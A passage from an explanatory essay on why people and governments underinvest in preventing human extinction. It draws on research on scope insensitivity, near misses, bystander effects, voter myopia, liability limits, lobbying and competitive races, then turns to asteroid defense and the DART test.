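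The bird survey has a serious flaw, though. It also told people that the deaths represented "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the waterfowl population, so the three problems would have looked similar and very small to someone who thought in percentages. The researchers were also working for Exxon, which had an interest in discrediting such surveys because courts could use them to put a price on the damage from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

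Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, defended such surveys and blamed poor design when people offered about the same amount for a larger program as for a smaller one. He argued that people may doubt the larger program would work, or may take a vaguely described one as a symbol of the whole environment. Of the 22 studies he reviewed, 18 found that people would pay more for a larger benefit. In another famous example, Kahneman had reported that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area, but Carson read the figures off Kahneman's graph and found a difference of 50%.

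Even when people pay significantly more to prevent a larger harm, the amount they pay rises far less than the harm does. Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent Arctic oil spills of four different sizes. In the main analysis, the answers differed clearly only between the very large and small spills. Yudkowsky cites a study of the risk of death from chlorinated drinking water in which a risk about 600 times larger raised the average payment from $3.78 to $15.23, a factor of four. At that rate, each tenfold increase in deaths raises the payment by about 65%, and people would pay only about four times as much to save eight billion lives as to save ten million. This is partly because people can't afford to pay in proportion, which in the water study would have meant 600 times $3.78, or almost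 $2,300.

This would help explain why people don't treat extinction as hundreds of times worse than an ordinary disaster, but not why they spend so little on preventing it. If every American household paid $25, the median answer for 2,000 ducks, the total would be over $3 billion, about eight times the narrow count of what the world spends each year on preventing extinction. People who are insensitive to scope pay too much for small problems as well as too little for large ones, so something else must be keeping spending on preventing extinction near zero.

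### Psychic numbing and the limits of imagination

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in 1962 and found that many had stopped feeling anything within minutes of the explosion, though they knew what was happening around them. He called the lasting form of this "psychic numbing" and later applied the term to people who lived calmly under the threat of nuclear war. The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term for a milder and more general effect, in which feeling weakens as the number of victims grows.

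In a 1997 paper, David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people about a program that would bring clean water to Rwandan refugees and save 4,500 lives. People favored it more strongly if the refugee camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000. They seem to have responded to the proportion of people saved. Slovic found the same effect in another study, which Yudkowsky describes. People supported buying safety equipment for an airport more strongly if it would save "98% of 150 lives" than if it would save 150 lives.

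This finding makes it harder to explain the neglect of extinction by numbing, because preventing extinction saves 100% of the people at risk and should therefore be very popular. But Shulman and Thornley's program would lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, which sounds trivial. People who think in proportions could therefore be keen to prevent extinction but indifferent to any program that would help do so.

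In Slovic's best-known experiment, with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein in 2007, participants received five dollars and could donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. But Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman found no difference when they repeated the study in 2023 with about 1,000 people and hypothetical donations. They also found signs that journals had been publishing experiments that found an effect and not those that didn't.

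Human extinction also differs from a famine in Mali because it would kill the donor in an American laboratory and everyone that donor loves. Yudkowsky thinks people fail to notice this. He says that people who would be horrified by a plan to wipe out Britain, or by a doctor's news that their child has cancer, will calmly discuss the end of humanity. He suspects that very large disasters make people switch to a different way of thinking, the one they use for myths and novels, but he admits that this is only his impression.

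The German philosopher Günther Anders had made a similar argument long before these experiments. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he wrote that people can now make far more than they can imagine. They can kill thousands, but can picture perhaps ten dead and mourn only one. He called this difference the "Promethean gap" and thought it blinded people to the danger of nuclear war. Some things, in his view, are too big to frighten anyone. He proposed that people practice imagining and fearing on a larger scale.

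Anders went further than Slovic by also describing the people who build the weapons, each of whom does a small technical job and never has to picture the result. This plausibly explains how decent people can work on terrible things, but Anders offered it as philosophy and didn't test it. People also don't always need to imagine a danger to guard against it. No engineer can picture a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, yet engineers build airliners to that standard because a rule requires it.

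### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not. The business professors Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have found that people often become less careful after a near miss.

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants judged a manager whose mistakes had let a spacecraft launch with a design flaw. Some read that the mission succeeded, others that the flaw caused a problem but the mission survived because the sun happened to be in the right place, and others that the mission ended in disaster. The manager's decisions were the same in every version. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and much lower after the disaster.

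Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin then studied hurricanes instead of spacecraft. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports that people who read about earlier storms that did no damage were less likely to buy flood insurance. They were also less willing to evacuate, even when they knew the statistical chance of damage. Specialists in risk and natural disasters made the same mistake as the public.

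*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur take more risks afterwards, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, thinks that a near miss changes how dangerous an event feels rather than how likely people think it is. The effect doesn't always appear outside the laboratory. Dillon cites a study of South Carolina, where many people evacuated in 1996 for a hurricane that struck North Carolina instead. The false alarm had only a minor effect on whether they evacuated for the next hurricane.

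Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose a safeguard against accidental nuclear war is equally likely to be very good, stopping 99% of false alarms, or poor, stopping 50%. If it stops one false alarm, the chance that it is the good one rises from 50% to 66%, and the chance that it will fail next time drops from about 25% to 17%. But someone who had no idea that false alarms happened also learns that they do, and this may well raise their estimate of the danger by more than the safeguard's success lowers it. It is a mistake to count the success and ignore what the false alarm reveals about the danger.

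This makes near misses one of the more promising explanations for how officials treat nuclear weapons. Tinsley argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that near misses come before many, if not most, man-made disasters and that organizations often fail to learn from them. The explanation works less well for the public, because people can't draw false comfort from a near miss they have never heard of, and Tegmark complained that hardly anybody has heard of Arkhipov. There have also been few near misses with engineered pandemics or runaway AI for people to misread, at least until this summer.

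### Bystanders

In the late 1960s, Bibb Latané and John Darley left people in a room and let smoke in under the door. Yudkowsky reports that 75% of those who were alone reported the smoke. When three people were in the room, somebody reported it only 38% of the time. If the three had acted independently, at least one would have reported it about 98% of the time. When the other two people were actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% of participants reported it, even as the room grew hazy. In a similar experiment, 85% of people helped a student who seemed to be having a seizure if they thought nobody else could hear, but only 31% did if they thought several others could.

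Psychologists usually give two reasons why people in groups often fail to act. People in a group feel less responsible, because somebody else might act. They also look to others to find out whether there is an emergency, and everyone else is doing the same while trying to look calm. Selfishness can't explain the results of the smoke experiment, since the participants were in danger themselves.

Bystanders are more helpful in real emergencies. A 2011 review by Peter Fischer and colleagues found that the bystander effect was weaker in dangerous situations, which people recognize more quickly. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security camera footage of 219 public fights and arguments in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten incidents, and someone was more likely to help when more people were present.

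Yudkowsky suggests that people who ask why nobody is doing more about extinction may be checking how others react, like the participants in Latané and Darley's smoke experiment. The comparison suits AI, where many people only half believe there is an emergency and wait to see whether sensible people are alarmed. But the participants had minutes to react and an obvious person to tell, whereas someone worried about engineered viruses has years to think and nobody in particular to tell.

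One part of the theory would be easy to test on extinction. If people stay quiet because they think others are calm, they should underestimate how worried others are. Americans do underestimate each other's support for climate policy. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber found in 2022 that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average American guessed about 40%. A pollster could ask people how worried they are about AI and how worried they think others are, then tell a random half of them that most Americans are worried and see whether that half becomes more willing to act.

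### A limited capacity for worry

The psychologist Weber also proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one danger makes them worry less about others. Concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008, which was some evidence for the idea. COVID-19 was a much better test because it arrived suddenly and frightened nearly everyone.

In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Respondents' views on the seriousness of climate change barely changed. Three of the four measures showed no significant change, and the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Even after three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than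 COVID-19, and 33% thought the reverse.

People did talk less about the climate. From March 2019 to February 2020, 0.145% of British tweets with a known location included the word "climate". Over the next six months, the share was 0.064%. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China, where attention to climate change fell as worry about COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. An early version of that study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reports the same for terrorism, which has no obvious connection with a pandemic. The researchers included Weber, and their results are some of the best evidence against her hypothesis.

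People therefore seem to have limited attention but not limited worry. Of all the borrowed explanations, this one best fits the surveys on extinction, because it allows for people being very concerned about extinction while giving it low priority. It also fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that warnings about extinction by AI don't distract people from AI's present harms. But limited attention explains only why some dangers must get less attention than others, not why extinction gets less than the price of food.

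### The absurdity heuristic

Tegmark's explanation is that people dismiss whatever sounds absurd. In the MIRI interview, Muehlhauser quoted the supporting evolutionary argument that natural selection gave people good intuitions about things that mattered to their ancestors, such as the path of a flying rock, but none about anything much larger, smaller or faster. Physics has repeatedly turned out stranger than common sense allows. Tegmark adds that people fear snakes by instinct but had to learn to fear guns, so they will have to learn to fear AI too. He says the scientists he knows who reject the argument about AI haven't been interested enough to study it, and don't object to any particular step.

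The best support for the heuristic is that few of the Britons Elsey and Moss surveyed named AI without a list to prompt them. But some Americans told YouGov they were concerned about an alien invasion, so a danger can sound absurd and still worry people. People also rank nuclear war low, though hardly anyone finds it absurd. The heuristic might explain why people were slow to take AI seriously, but it can't explain why they also neglect nuclear war, the most familiar danger of all.

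Distrusting conclusions that sound absurd is often a good rule. Nearly every prediction that the world was about to end has sounded absurd and turned out to be wrong, and nobody has time to study them all. Tegmark's examples come from physics, where experiments can show that intuition is wrong. No experiment can settle whether AI will cause human extinction, so someone who distrusts that conclusion has less reason to change their mind.

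### Dangers that people overestimate

The same research includes many cases of people worrying too much. Lichtenstein's participants overestimated rare causes of death, and human extinction is about as rare as any cause of death. Yudkowsky describes a study of business students about to fly to Thailand. One group would pay an average of $17.19 for insurance against terrorism on the flight home, while another would pay only $7.44 for insurance covering the entire trip, including that flight. The specific danger was easier to picture, so it frightened them more than a general one that included it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which Gigerenzer estimated caused about 1,500 more road deaths over the following year.

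Slovic's own work on dread predicts that people will exaggerate the risk of extinction. In surveys that he summarized in 1987, people feared a technology more if it seemed uncontrollable, new and able to kill many people at once. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Few dangers seem to meet those conditions better than runaway AI or an engineered plague. Someone who emphasized these findings over others in the psychological literature could therefore conclude that society must be spending far too much on existential risk.

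Yudkowsky warned that any true idea people dislike will seem to fit at least one known error. He thinks one should look for factual mistakes in an argument before attributing it to the psychology of the person who makes it. This applies equally to Tegmark, who attributes complacency to bias, and to Pinker, who attributes alarm to an overactive imagination.

### What would tell the two cases apart

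How people judge a rare danger may depend partly on how they learn about it. In 2004 Hertwig, Greg Barron, Weber and Ido Erev had people choose between gambles, some after reading the probabilities and others after trying each gamble as often as they liked. Those who read the probabilities gave rare outcomes too much weight, while those who tried the gambles gave them too little, mainly because they had seldom or never seen the rare outcome. Similarly, many people who live in a flood zone for years never see a flood.

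Human extinction has never happened in anyone's experience, and people encounter the danger only through descriptions, in a film, a news report or a pollster's question. They might therefore overrate it while they are reading or hearing about it and ignore it the rest of the time. This would explain why people express so much concern in surveys but do so little about it, without assuming that they are complacent or alarmist by nature. Nobody seems to have tested this idea on extinction.

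Researchers could test these explanations by having a random half of a large sample read about a danger, then asking everyone how likely it is and what they would pay to reduce it, both immediately and a month later. If the description account is right, the readers' estimates and offers should start high and then fall. If people neglect extinction because they can't imagine it, vivid material should raise their answers much more than dry statistics. If scope insensitivity is the cause, people should offer nearly the same amount to prevent extinction as to prevent a disaster that kills a million.

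None of this would show whether people worry too little or too much, because that also requires knowing the real risk. Researchers can call flood victims careless because they know roughly how often rivers flood. Estimates of the risk from AI differ so much that whether a person seems complacent or hysterical can depend on which estimate is used.

Asteroids are the exception, since astronomers can calculate how often large ones strike. Ord puts the risk from them at one in a million this century, yet Britons in YouGov's 2016 survey picked meteor strikes as a likely cause of extinction almost as often as pandemics. People therefore seem to worry too much about the one extinction-level danger whose probability is reasonably well known.

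## Why governments underinvest in prevention

A society could neglect its own survival even if every member judged the danger accurately. Suppose someone is considering giving $100 toward preventing an engineered pandemic. Everyone on Earth shares whatever safety the money buys, so the donor gets about one eight-billionth of it and would be better protected by spending the $100 on smoke alarms. Protection against extinction is a public good because people benefit from it whether or not they paid, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others. Governments exist partly to solve this problem by making everyone pay through taxes, but no government can tax the whole world.

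### When one country pays for everyone

A hypothetical country has 4% of the world's people, about the same share as the United States. Its government is considering five programs, each of which would cost $1 billion and lower the risk of a global catastrophe. Everyone in the world would benefit equally, so the country's own citizens would receive 4% of the gain.

| Program | Gain to the world | Gain to the country's own citizens |
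|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $4 billion |
| B | $50 billion | $2 billion |
| C | $25 billion | $1 billion |
| D | $10 billion | $400 million |
| E | $2 billion | $80 million |

A government that cares only about its own citizens will fund A and B. It will stop at C, where the gain at home just equals the cost and the gain to the world is 25 times larger. It will reject D and E, though both are well worth their cost for humanity as a whole. In general, a country that gets a share *s* of the benefit stops spending when another dollar would bring the world 1/*s* dollars in benefits, while the world as a whole should keep spending until another dollar returns only one dollar in benefits.

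For Denmark, with six million people, 1/*s* is almost $1,400, so a small country has little reason to fund anything. The large country may also hold back, because it gets $6 billion of safety for free if others pay for A and B first.

Measuring a country's share of the benefits by its population probably overstates underinvestment by rich countries. Cost-benefit analysis values safety by what people will pay for it, and Americans earn about a quarter of the world's income. On that measure, the United States would stop spending on prevention when an extra dollar brought the world about $4 in benefits, rather than the $25 implied by its share of the world's population.

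The shortfall is larger when future generations are counted. If one later generation of the same size counts as much as the present one, program C is worth $50 billion, and the citizens who pay for it still get only $1 billion of that. Countries can bargain with each other by promising to pay if the others do, but people who haven't been born can't offer anything in return or vote out a government that ignored them. The government can borrow and leave them to repay part of the debt, but they have no say in what it buys.

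Free-riding can't fully explain why the United States hasn't funded the $400 billion program that Shulman and Thornley propose. If they are right about how well it would work, its benefits to Americans alone would exceed its cost, so the United States should fund it without help. They contrast it with a hypothetical program that would reduce the risk equally but cost $1 trillion, which would be worthwhile only for a group of countries that split the cost. Free-riding could explain why nobody funds a program like that. Wiener and Hamilton (2025), in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, make a similar point about microbes that a spacecraft might bring back from another planet. No country has a reason to pay the whole cost of prevention, but each has a reason to pay something, because its own people would be in danger.

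Countries may also do better than the table suggests if they know exactly where the danger begins. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett 2016) uses simple game theory to work out when rational players will let a catastrophe happen even though preventing it is in their collective interest. Suppose ten countries know that disaster will follow unless they cut pollution by 100 units, and each has promised to cut ten. Any country that breaks its promise brings the disaster on itself, so each has a selfish reason to make its cuts. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 units, breaking a promise makes disaster only ten percentage points more likely, and a country may be tempted to do so to save money.

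In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how uncertainty affects cooperation, using groups of students who played for real money. Groups that knew how much they had to contribute to avoid a disaster mostly avoided it, while groups that didn't know mostly failed. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference. These results are discouraging for preventing disasters from AI and engineered pathogens, because nobody knows how much safety work is enough.

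### What voters reward

Elected governments may neglect a danger because voters give them no credit for preventing it. The best-known evidence concerns ordinary natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending, disaster damage and votes in American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, including payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and $195 million a year on preparedness, including flood control and earthquake planning.

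Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself across elections and adjusted for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as the state of the economy. This let them test whether a county voted more heavily for the president's party when it received unusually large amounts of either kind of spending.

Disaster relief won votes, but only when it was paid to individuals. Money for shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not have this effect. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points there, and an extra vote cost about $27,000 on average. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even though each dollar prevented an estimated $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in all.

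The $7 figure has a wide margin of error, from about $1.60 to $13. The government had also probably paid for the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would achieve less than the average one. According to *Ancestry Diversity and Investment in Hazard Mitigation* (2021), American studies that followed federal programs over time found savings of between $1.15 and $7 per dollar, and at the low end preparedness is only just worth the money.

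Healy and Malhotra also examined why voters ignored preparedness spending. The explanation that held up best was that people reward money they receive personally. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward it if they were paid directly. The evidence did not support two other explanations, that voters credited projects to the wrong president or that they noticed only the biggest projects. Projects that began and ended within one term won no votes either, and the biggest projects did no better.

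Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't value prevention. Election results show only what voters rewarded, and voters can't reward prevention measures, such as levees, that they have never heard of. In 2021 Gilens and colleagues asked 2,932 American adults directly, and 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people who distrusted the government also put prevention first. Respondents still preferred prevention after being given a list of arguments for relief, and they favored imaginary governors who had spent more on prevention.

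People often say they support things that they won't pay for, but Gilens and colleagues also checked real votes. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were just as likely to pass as other measures. Healy and Malhotra describe one from 2006, when 64% of California voters agreed to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, mostly in the Central Valley. Support was even higher in Los Angeles County, which had little to gain. But the vote came a year after Hurricane Katrina, and the campaign for the measure used it as a warning.

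Politicians may misjudge what voters want. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Yet Gilens and colleagues report that the state legislators surveyed for the paper wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

Voters can want prevention and still fail to reward it, because prevented disasters don't make the news. A government that wants credit may have to advertise its work. In the late 1990s FEMA, the federal disaster agency, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million through Project Impact, a program that involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9 points better in those communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since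 the communities may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the program in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage the program had helped to limit. In April 2025 FEMA also cancelled its main program of preparedness grants, but a federal court ruled that December that the cancellation was unlawful.

A politician should expect even less credit for preventing human extinction than for preventing floods. Floods happen often enough that voters remember why they need levees, and people can compare a protected town with an unprotected one. A program that prevents extinction leaves the world looking just as it did before. However, prevention wouldn't have to compete with relief for money, because extinction would leave nobody to receive relief.

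### Why courts and regulators act too late

In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener called the neglect of rare, extreme disasters the "tragedy of the uncommons", a play on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin something they share, such as a fishery, by each taking too much. Wiener and Hamilton give three causes of this neglect. People have no recent example to alarm them, the number of victims numbs their feelings, and the law no longer deters anyone. The evidence that the first two causes, which are psychological, apply to extinction is mixed, but the legal cause doesn't depend on psychology.

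Courts encourage people to be careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a laboratory that has one chance in 1,000 of starting a pandemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $1 million. If it cares only about profit, it will spend no more than that on safety. If the catastrophe also destroyed the courts, no one could hold the company liable.

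Governments sometimes limit liability on purpose. American law caps the nuclear power industry's liability for a single accident at about $16 billion, while the Japanese government estimates the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at close to $200 billion. Congress introduced the cap in 1957 because companies were unwilling to build reactors without one.

Allowing more lawsuits wouldn't necessarily help. *Litigating Catastrophe*, an article in the *California Law Review*, concludes that suits over sea-level rise probably make society safer, but that some suits over wildfires probably make it less safe. The effect of a suit depends largely on whether the defendant is causing the danger or trying to reduce it.

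Regulators also learn from accidents, as they have with airliners. To prevent extinction, they would have to rely on forecasts, which companies can dispute and judges may consider speculative. Wiener and Hamilton recommend that agencies plan from the start to revise their rules as they learn more. This should work for dangers that produce smaller accidents first, as engineered pathogens might, but it would be much less useful if the first serious accident could cause extinction.

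Wiener and Hamilton also warn that precautions can create risks of their own. For example, settling another planet might let humanity survive a disaster on Earth, but traffic between the two planets could bring back harmful organisms. A regulator who considers only one of these dangers could increase the total risk.

### People who gain from the danger

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake per member often defeats a large group with more at stake in total. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $1 billion each and benefit 340 million people by $100 each. The public would gain $34 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion. But each company can justify spending millions on lobbyists, while hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to lobby for $100 that they will get anyway if other people do it.

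The best measurements of lobbying over prevention come from climate policy. Robert Brulle found in 2018 that organizations spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress about climate change between 2000 and 2016. The fossil fuel, transport and electricity industries outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one. Spending doesn't prove influence, but Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) tried to estimate lobbying's effect on the main climate bill of 2009 and 2010. They used share prices to work out which companies stood to gain or lose, and concluded that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points.

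Local jobs can have a similar effect. For years, Congress's annual defense laws have barred the Pentagon from spending money to lower the alert level of land-based nuclear missiles. Senators from the states that host the missiles have been among the ban's strongest supporters. They may sincerely believe that the missiles deter an attack, but their states would also lose jobs and contracts if the missile force shrank.

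Special interests cannot explain every case of neglect. Hardly anyone profits from asteroids or natural pandemics, and governments were slow to prepare for those too. Some industries have also lobbied for safety when it suited them, as American carmakers did when they paid for the campaign for seat belt laws.

### When restraint helps a rival

Competitors have a reason to take risks beyond the free-rider's wish to leave safety work to others, because holding back may give a rival the advantage. Suppose two companies are racing for a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning if both are careful or both hurry. If only one hurries, its chance rises to 90%. Each company that hurries also adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each of them 300.

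| What the companies do | Expected result for the first | Expected result for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 50 |
| Only the first hurries | 75 | −5 |
| Both hurry | 20 | 20 |

The first company does better by hurrying, whatever the second does. It gets 75 instead of 50 if the second is careful, and 20 instead of −5 if the second hurries. The same is true for the second company, so both hurry and get 20, when each would have got 50 if both had been careful.

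But the companies would stop racing if the disaster were harmful enough to them. Hurrying raises a company's expected winnings by 40 and its expected losses by 5% of the harm it would suffer in a disaster. Hurrying is therefore worthwhile only if that harm is less than 800, or eight times the prize. Most people would consider their own death and their family's worse than that. Rivalry alone can't explain why anyone would race if they thought doing so had a real chance of killing them. They must either think the risk is much smaller than 5% or expect their rival to be even more careless. The second belief is particularly dangerous, because both sides can hold it at once and each can see hurrying as a way to make the world safer.

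In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a more elaborate model of a race to build AI. In their model, the danger tends to grow with the number of teams. It can also grow when the teams know more about one another's progress, since a team that knows it is slightly behind may take fewer safety precautions to catch up.

The Cold War shows that rivals return restraint only some of the time. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans carried out more than 20 tests over the next year and a half, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. But in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. By then the Soviet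 Union was breaking up, and both governments feared losing control of the weapons more than losing an advantage.

### Looking for a captain

Tegmark complained that nobody has the job of keeping Earth safe. In 2022 the American senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters tried to give that job to a committee of federal agencies by introducing the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Congress passed a weaker version that December as part of its annual defense law. This version created no committee, but it required the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to assess global catastrophic risks, including human extinction, and to plan for the survival of civilians after a catastrophe. The agencies had to report to Congress within a year and then every ten years.

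The research organization RAND published the first assessment in October 2024, about ten months late. It covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. RAND concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing. The assessment keeps Congress informed about the risks, but the law gave nobody new authority to reduce them. A report every ten years is reasonable for supervolcanoes but far too slow for AI.

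Britain has published a register of national risks since 2008. The 2025 edition covers 89, and officials rate how likely each is and how bad it could plausibly get. A register makes it harder for ministries to ignore a danger or assume that another ministry is handling it. But the top rating for deaths begins at about 1,000, so a severe heatwave could get the same score as a war that killed most of the population. The ratings can also be badly wrong. The 2017 edition, published less than three years before Covid-19 arrived, treated pandemic flu as one of the gravest dangers but expected other new infectious diseases to kill up to about 100 people.

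A few countries have created offices to represent people who haven't been born yet. Israel's parliament set up a commission in 2001 that could demand information from the government and comment on bills, then let it lapse when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary created a similar commissioner in 2008 and reduced the post to a deputy ombudsman in 2012. Wales established a commissioner for future generations by law in 2015, but the commissioner can do little more than investigate and advise.

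In 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed regular reports on global risks and an "emergency platform" to bring governments, companies and international agencies together in a worldwide crisis. He also suggested that the Trusteeship Council, which has had no territories to supervise since 1994, take up the interests of future generations. At a summit in September 2024, governments adopted a Pact for the Future and a non-binding declaration on future generations, but they left the Trusteeship Council unchanged and didn't give Guterres the standing authority he wanted to start the emergency platform. Even as first proposed, the platform would have begun work only after a crisis started, so it was closer to relief than to prevention.

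The UN has made more progress on studying the dangers. Its first Global Risk Report, published in 2025, drew on a survey of more than 1,100 people in 136 countries, many of whom thought international institutions were poorly prepared. In late 2024 the General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. Britain, France and Russia voted against the panel, which is due to report in 2027. Tegmark had complained in 2014 that nobody had seriously modeled how the effects of a nuclear war would interact.

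International bodies rarely have the power to act on studies of existential risk. Even for asteroids, which no country wants to protect, Wiener and Hamilton point out that countries take part in the two main international groups voluntarily and that no body can make decisions for the whole planet. Giving anyone authority over nuclear weapons or AI would be much harder, because whoever held it would need the power to overrule the strongest countries, and those countries would have to agree to this.

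## Asteroids and pandemics: two case histories

Hardly anyone gains from asteroids or natural pandemics, so special interests and rivalry can't explain much about how governments have treated them. The United States has searched for dangerous asteroids for almost thirty years, although asteroids have killed nobody in that time. Yet it cut much of its pandemic preparation within a few years of the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed more than a million Americans.

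### How asteroids became a government program

Until 1980, few scientists thought of asteroids as a danger to whole species. That year the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two chemists reported that a thin layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out contained far more iridium than ordinary rock. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids. They calculated that an asteroid about ten kilometers wide had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight, killing plants and then the animals that depended on them. Many geologists preferred other explanations until 1991, when researchers identified a crater of the right age, about 180 kilometers wide, at Chicxulub in Mexico.

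In July 1994 astronomers watched more than 20 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. The same year, a House committee asked NASA to find, within ten years, the comets and asteroids more than a kilometer wide that cross the Earth's orbit. NASA opened an office for the work in 1998. The collision was not the only reason for this effort, because NASA had begun research on the problem in 1992, according to a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics.

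Finding an asteroid lets astronomers work out whether it threatens the Earth. Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometers wide will hit the Earth in a typical century at about one in 6,000. Astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids, and none is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Only the undiscovered 5% are still a concern, so the estimated chance for this century drops to about one in 120,000.

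In 2005 Congress set a harder target: finding 90% of asteroids at least 140 meters wide by 2020. Asteroids of that size could devastate a region but not end civilization. NASA fell far short. It had found about 10% of them by 2014, according to Physics Today's *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids* (2014). The figure given at a later House hearing was about 44%, according to the space news site Inside Outer Space. At that hearing, the astronomer Amy Mainzer blamed a lack of sensitive enough telescopes, according to the Space Foundation. NASA is building a more sensitive one, the NEO Surveyor, to detect asteroids by their heat. It will launch in September 2027 at the earliest, 22 years after Congress set the target. In October, NASA was still working on the spacecraft (NASA, 2026).

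Fear of asteroids may not be the main reason the budget grew. The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* notes that the two big increases, to $20 million in 2011 and $40 million in 2014, coincided with plans to send astronauts to an asteroid. Before the second increase, in February 2013, an 18-meter meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs and injured more than 1,000 people, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The explosion could also explain the 2014 increase, but it came too late to explain the one in 2011.

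### Whether Tegmark was fair in 2013

Tegmark included asteroid collisions in his list of risks a few weeks before the Chelyabinsk explosion. The charge of neglect was unfair for asteroids that could end humanity, because astronomers had already found nearly all of them and Congress had made a particular agency responsible for the search.

The spending was also reasonable compared with what people pay for their own safety. Ord estimates a one in a million chance per century that an asteroid ends humanity, which implies about three expected American deaths a year. At the official value of a life at the time, eliminating that risk would have been worth about $29 million a year to Americans, and NASA was spending about $20 million. A larger budget would still have been worthwhile, because other countries benefit too and smaller asteroids are much more likely to hit.

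Tegmark had a better case on those smaller asteroids and on deflection. Nobody had tried to push an asteroid off course. Even in 2014, only $1 million of the NASA asteroid program's $40 million budget went to planning how to deflect an asteroid or evacuate people from its path, according to AFP's *NASA asteroid defense program falls short* (2014). The NASA Office of Inspector General notes that the program had one full-time employee.

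### The DART test

NASA tried to deflect an asteroid in September 2022. It crashed a spacecraft called DART, which weighed a little over half a ton, into Dimorphos at about six kilometers a second. Dimorphos is around 150 meters wide and orbits a larger asteroid called Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. NASA chose a pair because astronomers could measure the effect from the ground by timing how often one asteroid passed in front of the other.

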